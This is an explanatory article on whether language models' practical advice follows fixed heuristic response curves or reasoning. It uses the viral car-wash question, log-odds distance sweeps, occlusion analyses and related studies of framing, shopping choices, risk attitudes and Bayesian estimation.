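# Do language model answers follow fixed heuristic response curves or reasoning?

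## What it means to say that a model answers by a fixed response curve

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their practical advice usually reads as though it came from thinking the problem through, but some researchers argue that it depends on a few features of the question, such as how far away a place is, and that these features shift the answer in the same direction whether or not they matter in the case at hand. Other researchers find that models' answers do reflect what a question requires, at least on some tasks or when the models write out their working first.

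In February 2026, a one-line question brought the disagreement to wide public attention: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

### How models answered

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, reports that the question was circulating online from early February. Most later work traces it to a February 15 Mastodon post by a user named Kévin, who had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

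Wunderlich, at Opper, ran the first large test, reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. He gave 53 models the bare question, a forced choice between "walk" and "drive", and a field for their reasons. On one call each, 42 answered "walk" and 11 answered "drive". He then called every model ten more times. Five were right all ten times: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Thirty-three were never right, and the other 15 varied from call to call (GPT-5 was right seven times and Gemini 2.5 Pro four times). About seven in ten people chose "drive" when given the same two options.

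In one of the 11 early successes, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories, which takes food, whose production pollutes. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but concluded "walk" every time. A single right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model took the car into account.

Results on newer models are mixed. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of 50 models with the original wording, 36 of 49 votes went to walking. But when Opper polled seven models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all seven chose driving. In another poll by Opper, GPT-5.5 answered "drive" and Claude Opus 4.7 answered "walk"; when Opper joined the first two sentences with an "and" in a separate poll, the two models swapped answers. Claude Fable 5 has also given both answers. It chose walking in a poll that Opper ran with the original wording,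 and suggested strolling over "to drop off the keys". In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, it chose driving and called the problem "a classic trick question". GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 also chose driving in that poll. Each of these polls took one answer per model, and Wunderlich's repeats show how much single answers can vary, so chance could explain the swaps as well as wording could. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the newest models in these polls.

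IBM reported that public reaction split between people who took the failure as proof that AI is not very intelligent and people who blamed an unclear question. The second group is partly right, because the question doesn't say the car is at home. But the typical wrong answer in Wunderlich's records was based on the short distance and the fuel saved, not on the car already being at the car wash.

One question cannot show how widely models fail in this way, as Yuzhe Tang notes in *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 such brainteasers. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, spotting the problem and declining to go along in 54.8% of cases, while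 eight models did so in less than 30%. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept items that a model had already failed during construction, so the results show that such traps exist in many domains but not how often models fail in everyday use.

### Cues, constraints and heuristics

The 50 meters in the question is a *cue*, a feature of the input that tends to go with one answer. The need to have the car at the car wash is a *constraint*, a fact, often unstated, that should decide the answer regardless of the cue. For most errands no such constraint applies, and distance is a good guide. A *heuristic*, such as "if it is near, walk", is a rule that uses only part of the relevant information and so gives wrong answers on some inputs.

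Wunderlich concludes that the 33 models with no right answers had learned this heuristic and could not override it. Their stated reasons fit this explanation. Jo sorted the failures of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that about 70% treated the question as a matter of distance, about 20% added environmental reasons, and about 10% acknowledged that the car had to be there but recommended walking anyway. However, showing that distance drives the answer requires varying the distance, and Wunderlich asked only about 50 meters. A model that recommended walking at every distance would have failed his test in the same way.

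The suspicion that models answer by simple rules predates chat assistants. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models relied on shared words, so they tended to accept that "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the doctor was paid by the actor". The usual tests contained few such sentences, so the models still scored well. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues gathered many such cases under the name *shortcut learning*, in which a system learns a rule that works on the standard tests but fails when conditions change. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places the car-wash failure in this line of research.

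Jo, like many who commented on the question online, related it to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while working out how to state in logic what a machine must know in order to act. Any action changes a few facts and leaves countless others as they were, and a program needs some way to determine which facts stay the same. Later writers extended the term to the question of which unstated facts matter. The car wash question fits both meanings, because walking there leaves the car where it was and that fact is left unstated. The parallel is loose, because a logic program lacked any fact that its makers had not supplied or made derivable, whereas a language model often has the relevant fact. Wu and colleagues revisited cases in which a model had identified the trap and complied anyway. When they removed the task, they could often elicit the relevant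 common sense from the same model.

### From an answer to a curve

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, researchers can read these probabilities directly and need not wait to see which word comes out. The *decision score* compares two of them:

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

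A positive score favors walking, a negative one favors driving, and zero means no preference. The score is a log-odds, and if only the two answers are in play it converts into a probability as follows:

P(walk) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Li and colleagues measured this on the car-wash question in six phrasings. Qwen3.5-27B averaged +2.2. Since e^2.2 is about 9, the odds are nine to one for walking, a probability of 90%. GPT-OSS-120B averaged −2.4, and e^(−2.4) is about 0.09, so the probability of walking is 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%.

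The same change in score can change the probability by very different amounts. Subtracting 2 from a score of +2.2 lowers the chance of "walk" from 90% to 55%, but subtracting 2 from +6 lowers it only from 99.8% to 98.2%. So a constraint can have a real effect on a model's score while barely changing the answers a user sees.

A *response curve* is the score plotted against the strength of a cue. For a trip to a coffee shop, the curve should slope down, from walking when the shop is near to driving when it is far. Li and colleagues found roughly *sigmoid*, or S-shaped, curves that are fairly level at short distances, fall in the middle, and then level off. We can't conclude much from the S shape alone, because the conversion formula above is also S-shaped. A plot of the *probability* of walking would have that shape even if the score fell in a straight line.

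### Three strengths of the claim

In one sense, every trained model answers by a fixed function. Its weights don't change after training, so the same input text gives the same probabilities for the next word, up to small numerical differences. Repeated calls can give different answers only because the software picks each word at random according to those probabilities. This would also be true of a model that reasoned perfectly.

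The claim becomes interesting when we add that only a few features of the input matter much, and that the effect of each does not depend on the rest of the input. Here d is the strength of the cue, and c is the context, meaning everything else in the question. People who speak of a fixed curve may mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest.

**The same shape in every context.** The preference for walking fades with distance in the same pattern whatever the errand, but the context may raise or lower the curve and may also stretch or flatten it:

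s = a(c) · g(d) + b(c), with a(c) greater than zero

This is the version that a high correlation between two curves supports. Correlation does not depend on the curves' height or vertical scale, so two curves can correlate almost perfectly even when one is three times as steep as the other.

**The same shape, moved by a constant.** Now stretching is out, and the context can only slide the whole curve up or down:

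s = g(d) + b(c)

A constraint that acts in this way produces a *shift*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's score for walking to a coffee shop is +3 at 50 meters, 0 at one kilometer and −3 at ten kilometers. If the need to bring the car shifts the curve by −2, the car-wash scores are +1, −2 and −5. This model gives the constraint the same weight at every distance but still recommends walking at 50 meters, because the score there remains positive. The claim is easy to test, because the coffee curve and a single car-wash measurement should be enough to predict the rest of the car-wash curve.

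The alternative to a shift is *gating*, where the constraint determines the answer at every strength of the cue. Li and colleagues would expect a gated car-wash curve to be flat and below zero throughout, since distance should not matter when the car has to come along. A big enough shift can look much the same because it also keeps the score below zero over the whole range tested, though the curve still slopes.

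**The same weights for every task.** Here the score is a sum over features, each multiplied by a weight that never changes:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The x's stand for things like nearness, low price or speed, coded so that a positive value favors the tempting option. If the model answered by a fixed response curve, one could measure how much nearness counts in car-wash and coffee questions and use the same number for a question about a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription. The claim would fail if nearness counted twice as much in one kind of task as in another, even if the curve within each task were smooth and regular.

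Support for a weaker version of the claim does not carry over to a stronger one. Li and colleagues report that the car-wash and coffee curves share a shape and differ by a roughly constant amount, which bears on the first two claims for errands of that type but not on the third. Any finite set of prompts gives only limited support for a claim about "every context".

### What counts as reasoning

Reasoning ordinarily means reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another, which is roughly the definition in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The nearest thing in a language model is a *chain of thought*, text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. A *reasoning model* is one whose developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought first. Whether these models deserve the name is disputed. Quanta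 Magazine cites researchers at Apple who found that the accuracy of such models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions, but it also cites gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI reasoning model solved in May 2026. Given this mixed record, "can models reason?" is probably too broad a question, and it is better to ask about particular tasks.

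A curve fitted to a model's immediate answers may also not fit the answers it gives after a chain of thought. Jo points out that once a model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, every later word depends on that sentence as well as on the question.

A narrower sense of "reasoning" is more useful for testing. In this sense, a model reasons about a question if its answer changes when a relevant fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. For example, the answer should switch to walking if the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, but it should not change if the car is a different color.

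This claim is about behavior and leaves open how the model computes its answer. A model that had memorized the viral question would get the original right, and Fable 5's remark about a classic trick question suggests how well known it has become. Memorization would help less with the gift card case, but a model could also get that right by using a large enough stock of separate rules, or a sum of weighted features in which the constraint had enough weight. A wrong answer does not prove that the model took no reasoning steps, since it might have taken sensible steps from a false premise. Li and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to behavior.

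The working sense also doesn't depend on what a model writes before its answer. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GLM-5.1 went ahead with the impossible task in 86.2% of the cases where it had explicitly recognized the trap. Those answers fail the test even though the model's own text contains the deciding fact.

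## Varying one cue: the car-wash curves

Wunderlich asked only about 50 meters, but Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured how the preference for walking changed. They released their paper in March 2026 and later revised it, drawing a more modest conclusion from much the same experiments.

### How the sweep works

The revision covers seven open-weight models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The first version covered all of these except GPT-OSS-120B.

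The researchers give a model the question, append a fixed line that begins "Final:", and measure the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. A model can split a word into pieces in more than one way, so they sum the probabilities of the variants. They then compute the decision score and average it over several wordings to reduce the influence of any single wording.

The 14 distances are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each about twice the one before. Each distance appears in two errands. In the car-wash errand, driving is right at every distance. A trip to a coffee shop is the control, because the right answer there depends on distance. In the first version, each point averaged over five wordings drawn from a set of seven, for 140 prompts per model.

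If the constraint acts as a gate, the car-wash curve should be flat and below zero. If it acts as a shift, the car-wash curve should match the coffee-shop curve lowered by a constant. If a model ignores the constraint completely, the two curves should coincide.

An example with invented numbers shows how these cases differ. Suppose a model's coffee-shop score is 6 at 10 meters and falls by 4 with every tenfold increase in distance d, measured in meters:

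s = 6 − 4 · log₁₀(d / 10)

The score reaches zero when log₁₀(d / 10) is 1.5, at about 316 meters. The table adds three possible car-wash curves.

| Invented scores | 10 m | 100 m | 1 km | 10 km | 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee shop | +6 | +2 | −2 | −6 | −10 |
| Car wash, shift of −2 | +4 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −12 |
| Car wash, shift of −7 | −1 | −5 | −9 | −13 | −17 |
| Car wash, gated | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

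A shift of −2 moves the crossing from 316 meters to 100. At 50 meters this model still gives walking a probability of about 77%, so it usually fails the viral question even though the constraint affects its answer. A shift of −7 makes the model favor driving at every distance in the table, with no gating. Its curve is still exactly as steep as the coffee-shop curve and correlates perfectly with it, so a high correlation doesn't show that a model gets the car wash wrong.

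The model with the shift of −7 and the gated model give the same answer at all five distances, but they would give different answers to a stronger cue. If the straight line continued down to one meter, the shifted model's score would be +3 and it would recommend walking, while the gated model would still recommend driving.

### What the curves look like

None of the seven models produced the flat curve that gating predicts. The correlation between a model's car-wash and coffee-shop curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the mean shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1.

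All seven models lean further toward driving when the errand is a car wash. A shift of −2.0 divides the odds of walking by about 7, and a shift of −10.1 divides them by about 24,000. Six of the models still prefer walking at short distances, and switch to "drive" only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. In a test with the car wash 10 kilometers away, all six would prefer the right answer, but distance alone could explain that.

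The first version's figures for individual models help explain how a large shift can leave the answer wrong. Qwen3-4B had a mean shift of −7.6 but still scored +12.8 for walking to a car wash 10 meters away. If its shift were the same at every distance, its coffee-shop score at 10 meters would be above +20. GPT-OSS-20B had a mean shift of only −1.9 and scored +2.7 at 10 meters. The constraint shifts Qwen3-4B's score four times as far on average, yet its score at 10 meters favors the wrong answer much more strongly. Score scales also differ widely between models, so the raw shift is a poor way to rank how well they handle the errand.

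GPT-OSS-120B is the only one of the seven models that favors driving even when the car wash is close. But its car-wash curve still falls as distance grows, like the coffee-shop curve. The constraint has only pushed the score below zero, much like the shift of −7 for the model in the invented example. GPT-OSS-120B gives the right answer, but distance, which should be irrelevant, still affects how strongly it prefers that answer.

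The shift is also only roughly constant. In several models, the gap between the two curves is larger at 10 meters than on average, so the car-wash curve is somewhat flatter than the coffee-shop curve as well as lower. Subtracting the 10-meter gap at every distance would therefore predict that these models switch to driving sooner than they do. The data fit the weaker claim that the curves share a general shape, which the context can lower and flatten, better than the claim that the shift is constant.

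### Price and heavy purchases

Li and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep on other cues and constraints. In one, they varied the price of an option that cannot provide what the user needs. In another, they varied the distance of a trip that requires carrying a sofa home, which is not possible on foot.

Models did better here than on the car wash. In the first version, the researchers report that five of six models behaved correctly on the price sweep. For the sofa, they also describe curves that stay on the correct side of zero however strong the cue is, and that look different from the control. This seems to conflict with the claim in the first version's abstract that the sigmoid pattern extends to cost.

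The sofa result matters more for the fixed-curve claim because the cue and the two options are the same as in the car-wash question. A model that added a fixed weight for "near" to a fixed weight for "there is a practical obstacle" should do about equally well on both errands. Instead, the weight of the obstacle seems to depend on what the obstacle is. Models may work out the consequences of a heavy load more reliably than those of a missing car, or text about sofas may mention vans and cars often enough that the word "sofa" itself favors driving. The sweep cannot separate these explanations.

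The first version includes two further sweeps. One varied how much time a person would save by carrying a 500-pound safe without help. Qwen3-4B recommended carrying it however little time that saved, while the larger Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B mostly did not. In the other, the researchers described a gas station in increasingly car-related words, and most models became more inclined to send the user there for a tire repair it does not offer. In the revision, Li and colleagues no longer treat these two sweeps as comparisons between a conflict and a control, leaving distance, price and heavy purchases as the only such comparisons.

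### Why the estimate of the distance effect changed

The most quotable number in the first version did not come from the sweeps. Li and colleagues wrote there that models apply "approximately context-independent sigmoid heuristics" and that the distance cue has 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal of washing the car. The ratio comes from *occlusion*, a method that replaces one part of the input and measures how the output changes:

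A(z) = s(question with part z replaced) − s(original question)

They did this for the distance phrase and the goal phrase, then divided the size of the distance effect by the size of the goal effect. They tried three kinds of replacement: a mask that blanks out the phrase, a neutral phrase, and a phrase that contradicts the original. The ratios of 8.7 to 38 use the contradicting phrases. With the neutral phrases, the ratios are 1.2 to 19, which is the range they give in the revision. The table shows the effects from the first version.

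| Model | Goal, neutral | Distance, neutral | Ratio | Goal, contradicted | Distance, contradicted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +7.5 | −14.9 | 2.0 | +3.5 | −30.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.7 | −5.0 | 7.1 | +0.8 | −30.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.9 | −17.1 | 19.0 | +0.7 | −23.8 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.9 | −5.8 | 6.4 | −0.4 | −10.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.3 | −2.7 | 1.2 | +0.8 | −7.7 | 9.3 |
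| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.6 | −1.3 | 2.2 | −0.2 | −3.0 | 14.4 |

The choice of replacement matters so much because a contradicting phrase adds new information. If the original question puts the car wash close by and the replacement puts it far away, the effect is the drop in score between those two points on the curve. In the invented example with the shift of −2, moving the car wash from 100 meters to 1 kilometer lowers the score by 4, which makes distance twice as influential as the constraint. Moving it from 100 meters to 100 kilometers lowers the score by 12, which makes distance six times as influential, even though the model is the same.

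The ratio is also less reliable when the divisor is small. The figure of 38 for Qwen3-8B comes from dividing by a goal effect of only 0.8, so another wording that moved the score by 1.6 would have halved the ratio. Wording can matter this much, since Qwen3-4B's sensitivity to the goal varied by a factor of 6.4 across paraphrases of the question, compared with 2.3 for its sensitivity to distance.

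The direction of the goal effect with neutral replacements is weak evidence that the models use the goal. A model that takes account of the constraint should lean more toward walking once the goal is removed, which raises the score. The score rose in all six models with these replacements, although most of the rises were small. Li and colleagues had planned to rely only on effects that agreed across the three kinds of replacement. The distance effect meets this standard in every model, but the goal effect changes sign between replacements in three of the six.

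Occlusion and the sweeps also give different estimates of how much the constraint matters. For Qwen3-4B, the neutral replacement raised the score by 7.5, almost exactly its mean shift in the sweep. For the other five models, the rise was only an eighth to a third of the shift. This may be because replacing the goal can leave "car wash" elsewhere in the question, which suggests why the user is going, whereas the coffee-shop control changes the destination as well.

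In the first version, Li and colleagues also masked single words of the goal phrase in Qwen3-4B. Words about washing slightly favored driving, while "car" and "vehicle" favored walking, and the effects largely canceled out. They took this as a sign of keyword associations. They noted that the largest single-word effect, 5.8, was about a fifth of the distance effect, but this compares masking a word with contradicting a phrase. Masking the distance phrase moved the score by 14.8, about two and a half times the largest single-word effect.

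The 1.2-to-19 range covers only the six models that fail. For GPT-OSS-120B, distance appears to matter about four times as much as the goal when the replacement is contradicting text (a ratio of 4.2), but only half as much when it is neutral text (0.5).

The revised argument therefore rests on the sweeps, and Li and colleagues now say the constraint shifts the decision. This is a better reading of data they already had. In the first version, Qwen3.5-27B had a mean shift of −13.4, the largest of the six models, but they described the goal's influence as weak because the curve kept its shape. A shift of that size divides the odds of walking by more than half a million. The sweeps do support the claim that the constraint rarely makes distance irrelevant.

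### Whether an S-shaped curve is a sign of a heuristic

An S-shaped curve has several possible explanations that don't involve a shortcut, although the phrase "sigmoid heuristics" suggests that the shape is itself evidence of a crude rule. Psychologists have long found similar curves when people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two tones is higher. Noise in how the brain represents the lights is enough to produce such a curve.

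Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives the S shape from optimal choice. A decision maker chooses between two actions, and a quantity t determines how much better the second action is than the first, written u(t). If t were known exactly, the best policy would be to switch abruptly at the point where u(t) changes sign. Zhang assumes that telling nearby values of t apart takes effort. The decision maker then picks p(t), the probability of choosing the second action at each value of t, so as to maximize

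∫ u(t) · p(t) dt − λ ∫ p′(t)² / [p(t) · (1 − p(t))] dt

This form applies when all values of t are equally likely beforehand. The first integral is the expected payoff. The second is the penalty for using information, which grows when the choice probability changes quickly between neighboring values, and λ scales this penalty. An abrupt switch would incur too large a penalty, so the best policy changes gradually. Zhang proves that if u(t) increases with t, any best policy other than always choosing the same action is S-shaped, changing fastest in the middle and leveling off toward the ends.

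Higher stakes bring the curve closer to an abrupt switch. In Zhang's simulation, an eightfold increase in the reward for a correct answer reduced the fitted rate of errors on the easiest cases from about 21% to 1%.

The theorem is about the probability of an action, whereas Li and colleagues plot log-odds. The inference from shape still fails, because in Zhang's solution the probability has zero slope at both ends of the range and never reaches zero or one, so the log-odds also level off at both ends. The shape also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis, since a curve that is S-shaped against the logarithm of distance can look quite different against distance in meters.

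For the coffee shop, we would expect a sensible decision maker with limited precision to produce an S-shaped curve, because driving becomes more attractive as the shop gets farther away.

The car wash is different because driving is better at every distance. According to Zhang, when one action is always better, the best policy is to choose it every time and gather no information, which gives a flat curve. The car-wash curve therefore counts against the models because it slopes, and a straight sloping line would count against them just as much.

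At 50 meters, even a modest chance that the car is at home should be enough to favor driving, because walking saves very little and arriving without the car wastes the trip. The possibility that the car is already at the car wash, which would make distance relevant again, is therefore a weak defense of the models' answers at that distance. Zhang's model is about decision makers for whom precision takes effort, and nothing in it suggests that a language model needs such effort to read a distance printed in the question. The model shows that sound reasoning could produce the S shape, but not that it does so in these language models.

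### What the score leaves out

The sweeps measure the model's preference right after "Final:", before it has written any reasoning. That preference can differ from the advice a user would get.

GPT-OSS-120B is the clearest case. It is the only one of the seven models that favors driving at this position, but Wunderlich found that it chose "drive" in only one of ten runs when it had to give both an answer and reasons. In Opper's later poll, it chose walking again, calling it "the simplest and most sensible choice".

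A wider set of written questions supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues' benchmark includes questions where some object has to be at the destination. GPT-OSS-120B answered 31.7% of these correctly, while Qwen3.5-27B, which prefers walking at short distances in the sweep, answered 78.3% correctly. Of the five models with results on both tests, GPT-OSS-120B is the only one that passes at the fixed position, and it does worst on the written questions. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), a follow-up study, also places both GPT-OSS models among those that apply constraints too little, and Qwen3.5-27B among those that give the constraint's answer even when the constraint is absent.

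Earlier models had the same problem. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared two ways of reading six chat models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One takes the most probable option at the first position of the reply, and the other takes the option given in the text the model then writes. On opinion questions, the two readings differed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in as few as 13% for the largest. On a standard knowledge test, they differed in 9% to 51% of cases.

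Part of this came from replies that opened with a pleasantry or a refusal. Li and colleagues avoid the first of these problems by supplying the start of the final line, so that an answer is the natural next word. But a fixed format can introduce its own bias. When Wang and colleagues showed the largest Llama 2 model a sample question with the answer "C", the first-position reading gave "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they instructed the model to begin with a letter.

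The sweeps show a hint of such a bias. GPT-OSS-20B's coffee-shop score never falls below zero, so by this measure it favors walking over driving even at 100 kilometers. It may simply favor the word "walk" in that position. A constant preference for one word would raise both curves equally. This would change where they cross zero, and so which models count as failing, but would cancel out when one curve is subtracted from the other. The estimates of the shift are therefore more trustworthy than the crossing distances.

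### Beyond three scenarios

Three scenarios is a small sample, and the argument relies mostly on the car-wash comparison, which uses a single pair of errands, a car wash and a coffee shop. The words "car wash" may favor driving by association, in which case part of the measured shift is not due to the need to bring the car. A trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card would be a closer control.

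Written answers to other questions offer some support for the idea that cues and constraints compete. In the revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues compared only the 19 scenarios that came with strong, medium and weak cues. Accuracy averaged 70% with a strong cue, 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one, and it rose at each step in 12 of 14 models. If the constraint gated the answer, cue strength should have made no difference. The first version, which did not limit the comparison to these scenarios, had found no consistent relationship between cue strength and accuracy, and had concluded that the failure did not come from competition between cues and constraints.

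This trend does not mean that models use the constraint better when the cue is weak, because the weak cue in the car-wash version is a distance of two miles, and a model could choose driving at that distance without using the constraint. Wu and colleagues found a related pattern in written answers from 12 models, which identified and refused impossible tasks less often as the number of distracting numbers in the question grew. However, their test varied how many numbers the question contained rather than the strength of a single numerical cue.

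The models in the sweeps are all open-weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge in the first version that they only infer from written answers that the same curves explain the failures of the leading commercial models.

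## Whether the curves stay the same when the context changes

The car-wash comparison changes only the errand. Other researchers have fitted curves to models' purchases, medical triage, investments and judgments of size, and most also changed the context to see whether the curve stayed the same.

### Intercepts and slopes

Suppose a model is choosing between plain and fancy jam. Its score for the fancy jar starts at 2 and falls by 1 for every extra dollar the jar costs. The user then mentions that the jam is a treat. The invented scores below show two ways the remark could affect the score.

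| Extra cost of the fancy jar | $0 | $2 | $4 | $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remark | +2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Treat, higher intercept | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Treat, flatter slope | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Either way, the break-even price rises from $2 to $4. Anyone who tested only a $3 price difference would see the model switch from plain to fancy but couldn't tell why.

If the remark raises the *intercept*, each extra dollar still takes one point off the fancy jar, and the treat is just one more reason to choose it. A model that added up separate features with fixed weights would behave like this. If the remark flattens the *slope*, each extra dollar takes off only half a point. Only a changed slope shows that the context alters how the model uses price.

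In general, let x be the strength of the cue, and let C be 1 when the context is present and 0 when it is absent:

s = b₀ + b₁x + b₂C + b₃Cx

The term b₂ is the shift. The term b₃, called an *interaction*, changes the slope from b₁ to b₁ + b₃. Gating is the extreme case in which b₁ + b₃ is zero.

Slopes need to be compared in log-odds, because a pure shift can make a probability curve look steeper or flatter. Even in log-odds, a changed slope has more than one explanation. If the slopes for price and quality both double, the model has become more decisive but still trades one against the other at the same rate. A slope can also change in a way that makes no sense, so a changed slope is not by itself a sign of reasoning.

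### Contexts that move the level

Rewording a question can easily cause a large change in how often models choose an answer. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose option B in 4.3% of 1,640 responses to one version of a question and 68.8% of 1,640 responses to a logically equivalent version. This is a failure of reasoning in the working sense, since no relevant fact had changed. But neither version varied the strength of a cue, so the slope of a response curve can't be estimated from this result.

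Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, measured level and slope separately. They asked 12 models to choose between a cheaper and a better version of each of 100 products, from chef's knives to dish soap. The cues were price and quality, and the context was a remark from the shopper that suggested either pleasure ("this feels like a reasonable treat") or usefulness ("just making a practical choice").

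Every model chose the better product more often after a pleasure remark, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. Calling the purchase a treat had the largest effect, raising the rate by 248% compared with calling it practical. Much of this is reasonable, because someone who wants a treat probably does want the better knife. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised the rate by 36%, which is harder to defend. The shopper had said they would keep any unspent balance, so choosing the cheaper product saved money either way.

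Remarks about other products also affected the models' choices. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov placed eight shopping questions before a question that had no remark. Models chose the better product 49% of the time when all eight included remarks about usefulness, and 74% of the time when all eight included remarks about pleasure.

### Contexts that change the slope

To measure slopes, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov multiplied the better product's price by ten factors between one and two, and separately rewrote its description at five levels of quality. For the ten models whose probabilities they could read, they fitted this regression to each sweep:

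score = β_H·H + β_R·log r + β_HR·H·log r + controls

A higher score means a stronger preference for the better product. H is 1 after a pleasure remark and 0 after a usefulness remark. r is either the price multiplier or the ratio of the two products' quality ratings. β_H is the change in level, and β_HR is the change in slope. A theory of human choice by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues predicts a positive β_HR in both sweeps, because a person buying a treat minds the price less and cares more about quality.

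Both slopes followed the human pattern in only 26% of the 50 combinations of model and remark, and both moved the opposite way in another 12%. The balance between price and quality must have changed in these cases. In the remaining 62%, the model became either more sensitive to both price and quality or less sensitive to both. A remark that only made the model more or less decisive could do that, so these cases are weak evidence that the balance changed.

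The direction of each cue's effect was much steadier than its size. After either kind of remark, every model chose the better product less often as its price rose and more often as its quality rose. On average, doubling the price ratio lowered the rate of choosing it by 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised the rate by 44 points.

The remarks changed the model's answers most where it had been close to indifferent without them. When Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov plotted the effect in log-odds, it still shrank as the model's initial preference grew stronger. A constant shift in log-odds, which would also change percentages most near indifference, therefore does not explain the pattern.

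Four Qwen 3 models were also tested in thinking mode, which produces a chain of thought before the answer. The remarks affected their choices at least as much as they did without thinking, and significantly more in the 8B and 14B versions. Thinking made both slopes follow the human pattern in all four models when the remarks said outright whether the shopper was focused on enjoying the product or on completing the purchase. Its effect on the slopes was inconsistent for the other kinds of remark.

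Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared slopes across whole tasks. Six models flew a simulated drone through wind, triaged simulated patients and divided money among assets of different volatility. In each task the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its decisions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5). They then fitted an *ordered logistic regression*, which extends the S-shaped curve to more than two ordered answers:

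ln[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θ_k − βx

Y is the decision category, x is the danger rating divided by 100, and θ_k is a threshold for each category k below the highest. The slope β measures how strongly decisions respond to believed danger. The researchers measured standing bias toward caution or risk by averaging the expected category over all levels of danger, which equals the area under the fitted curve.

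The bias was more consistent across tasks than the slope. Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks, from most to least cautious: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious in triage and investing. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation in bias between the drone and triage tasks was only 0.33, which could easily arise by chance. The models' order by slope varied from task to task.

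Grok 4's decisions were also less repeatable. In triage, it made its most common decision at a given level of danger 66% of the time, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fitted curve describes a model less well when the model makes different decisions at the same level of danger.

Even if the ordering of the models is stable, each model's own thresholds could differ between tasks. The slopes are harder to interpret, because the five categories mean different things for a drone and a portfolio, and because the horizontal axis is the model's own rating of danger. In the drone task, the model gave that rating after the flight, with a list of its collisions, so its steering could have influenced its belief about the danger as well as the other way around.

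### Slopes that ought to change

For some tasks, a good observer would not keep a fixed slope. Someone estimating a length from a blurred picture should rely less on the picture and more on what lengths are typical. *Bayesian* inference makes this precise by weighting each source by its precision τ, the inverse of its variance:

estimate = w·x + (1 − w)·m, where w = τₓ / (τₓ + τₘ)

Here x is the measurement and m is the typical value. The estimate is a straight line in x with slope w and intercept (1 − w)·m. Blur lowers w, which changes both the slope and the intercept, so the line pivots around the point where x = m. Suppose m is 0.5 and w falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The estimate for a measurement of 0.9 drops from 0.82 to 0.74, but the estimate for a measurement of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

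Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models on estimates of line length, position, distance and the duration of a conversation. Simply shifting every estimate toward the middle also gives a straight line with a slope below one, so a good fit in one condition is weak evidence of Bayesian behaviour. They therefore looked for changes in w when they blurred images, warned the model about noise, gave it a range of earlier values or lengthened the history of trials in the prompt. Each change should make a Bayesian observer shift its estimates further toward the typical value.

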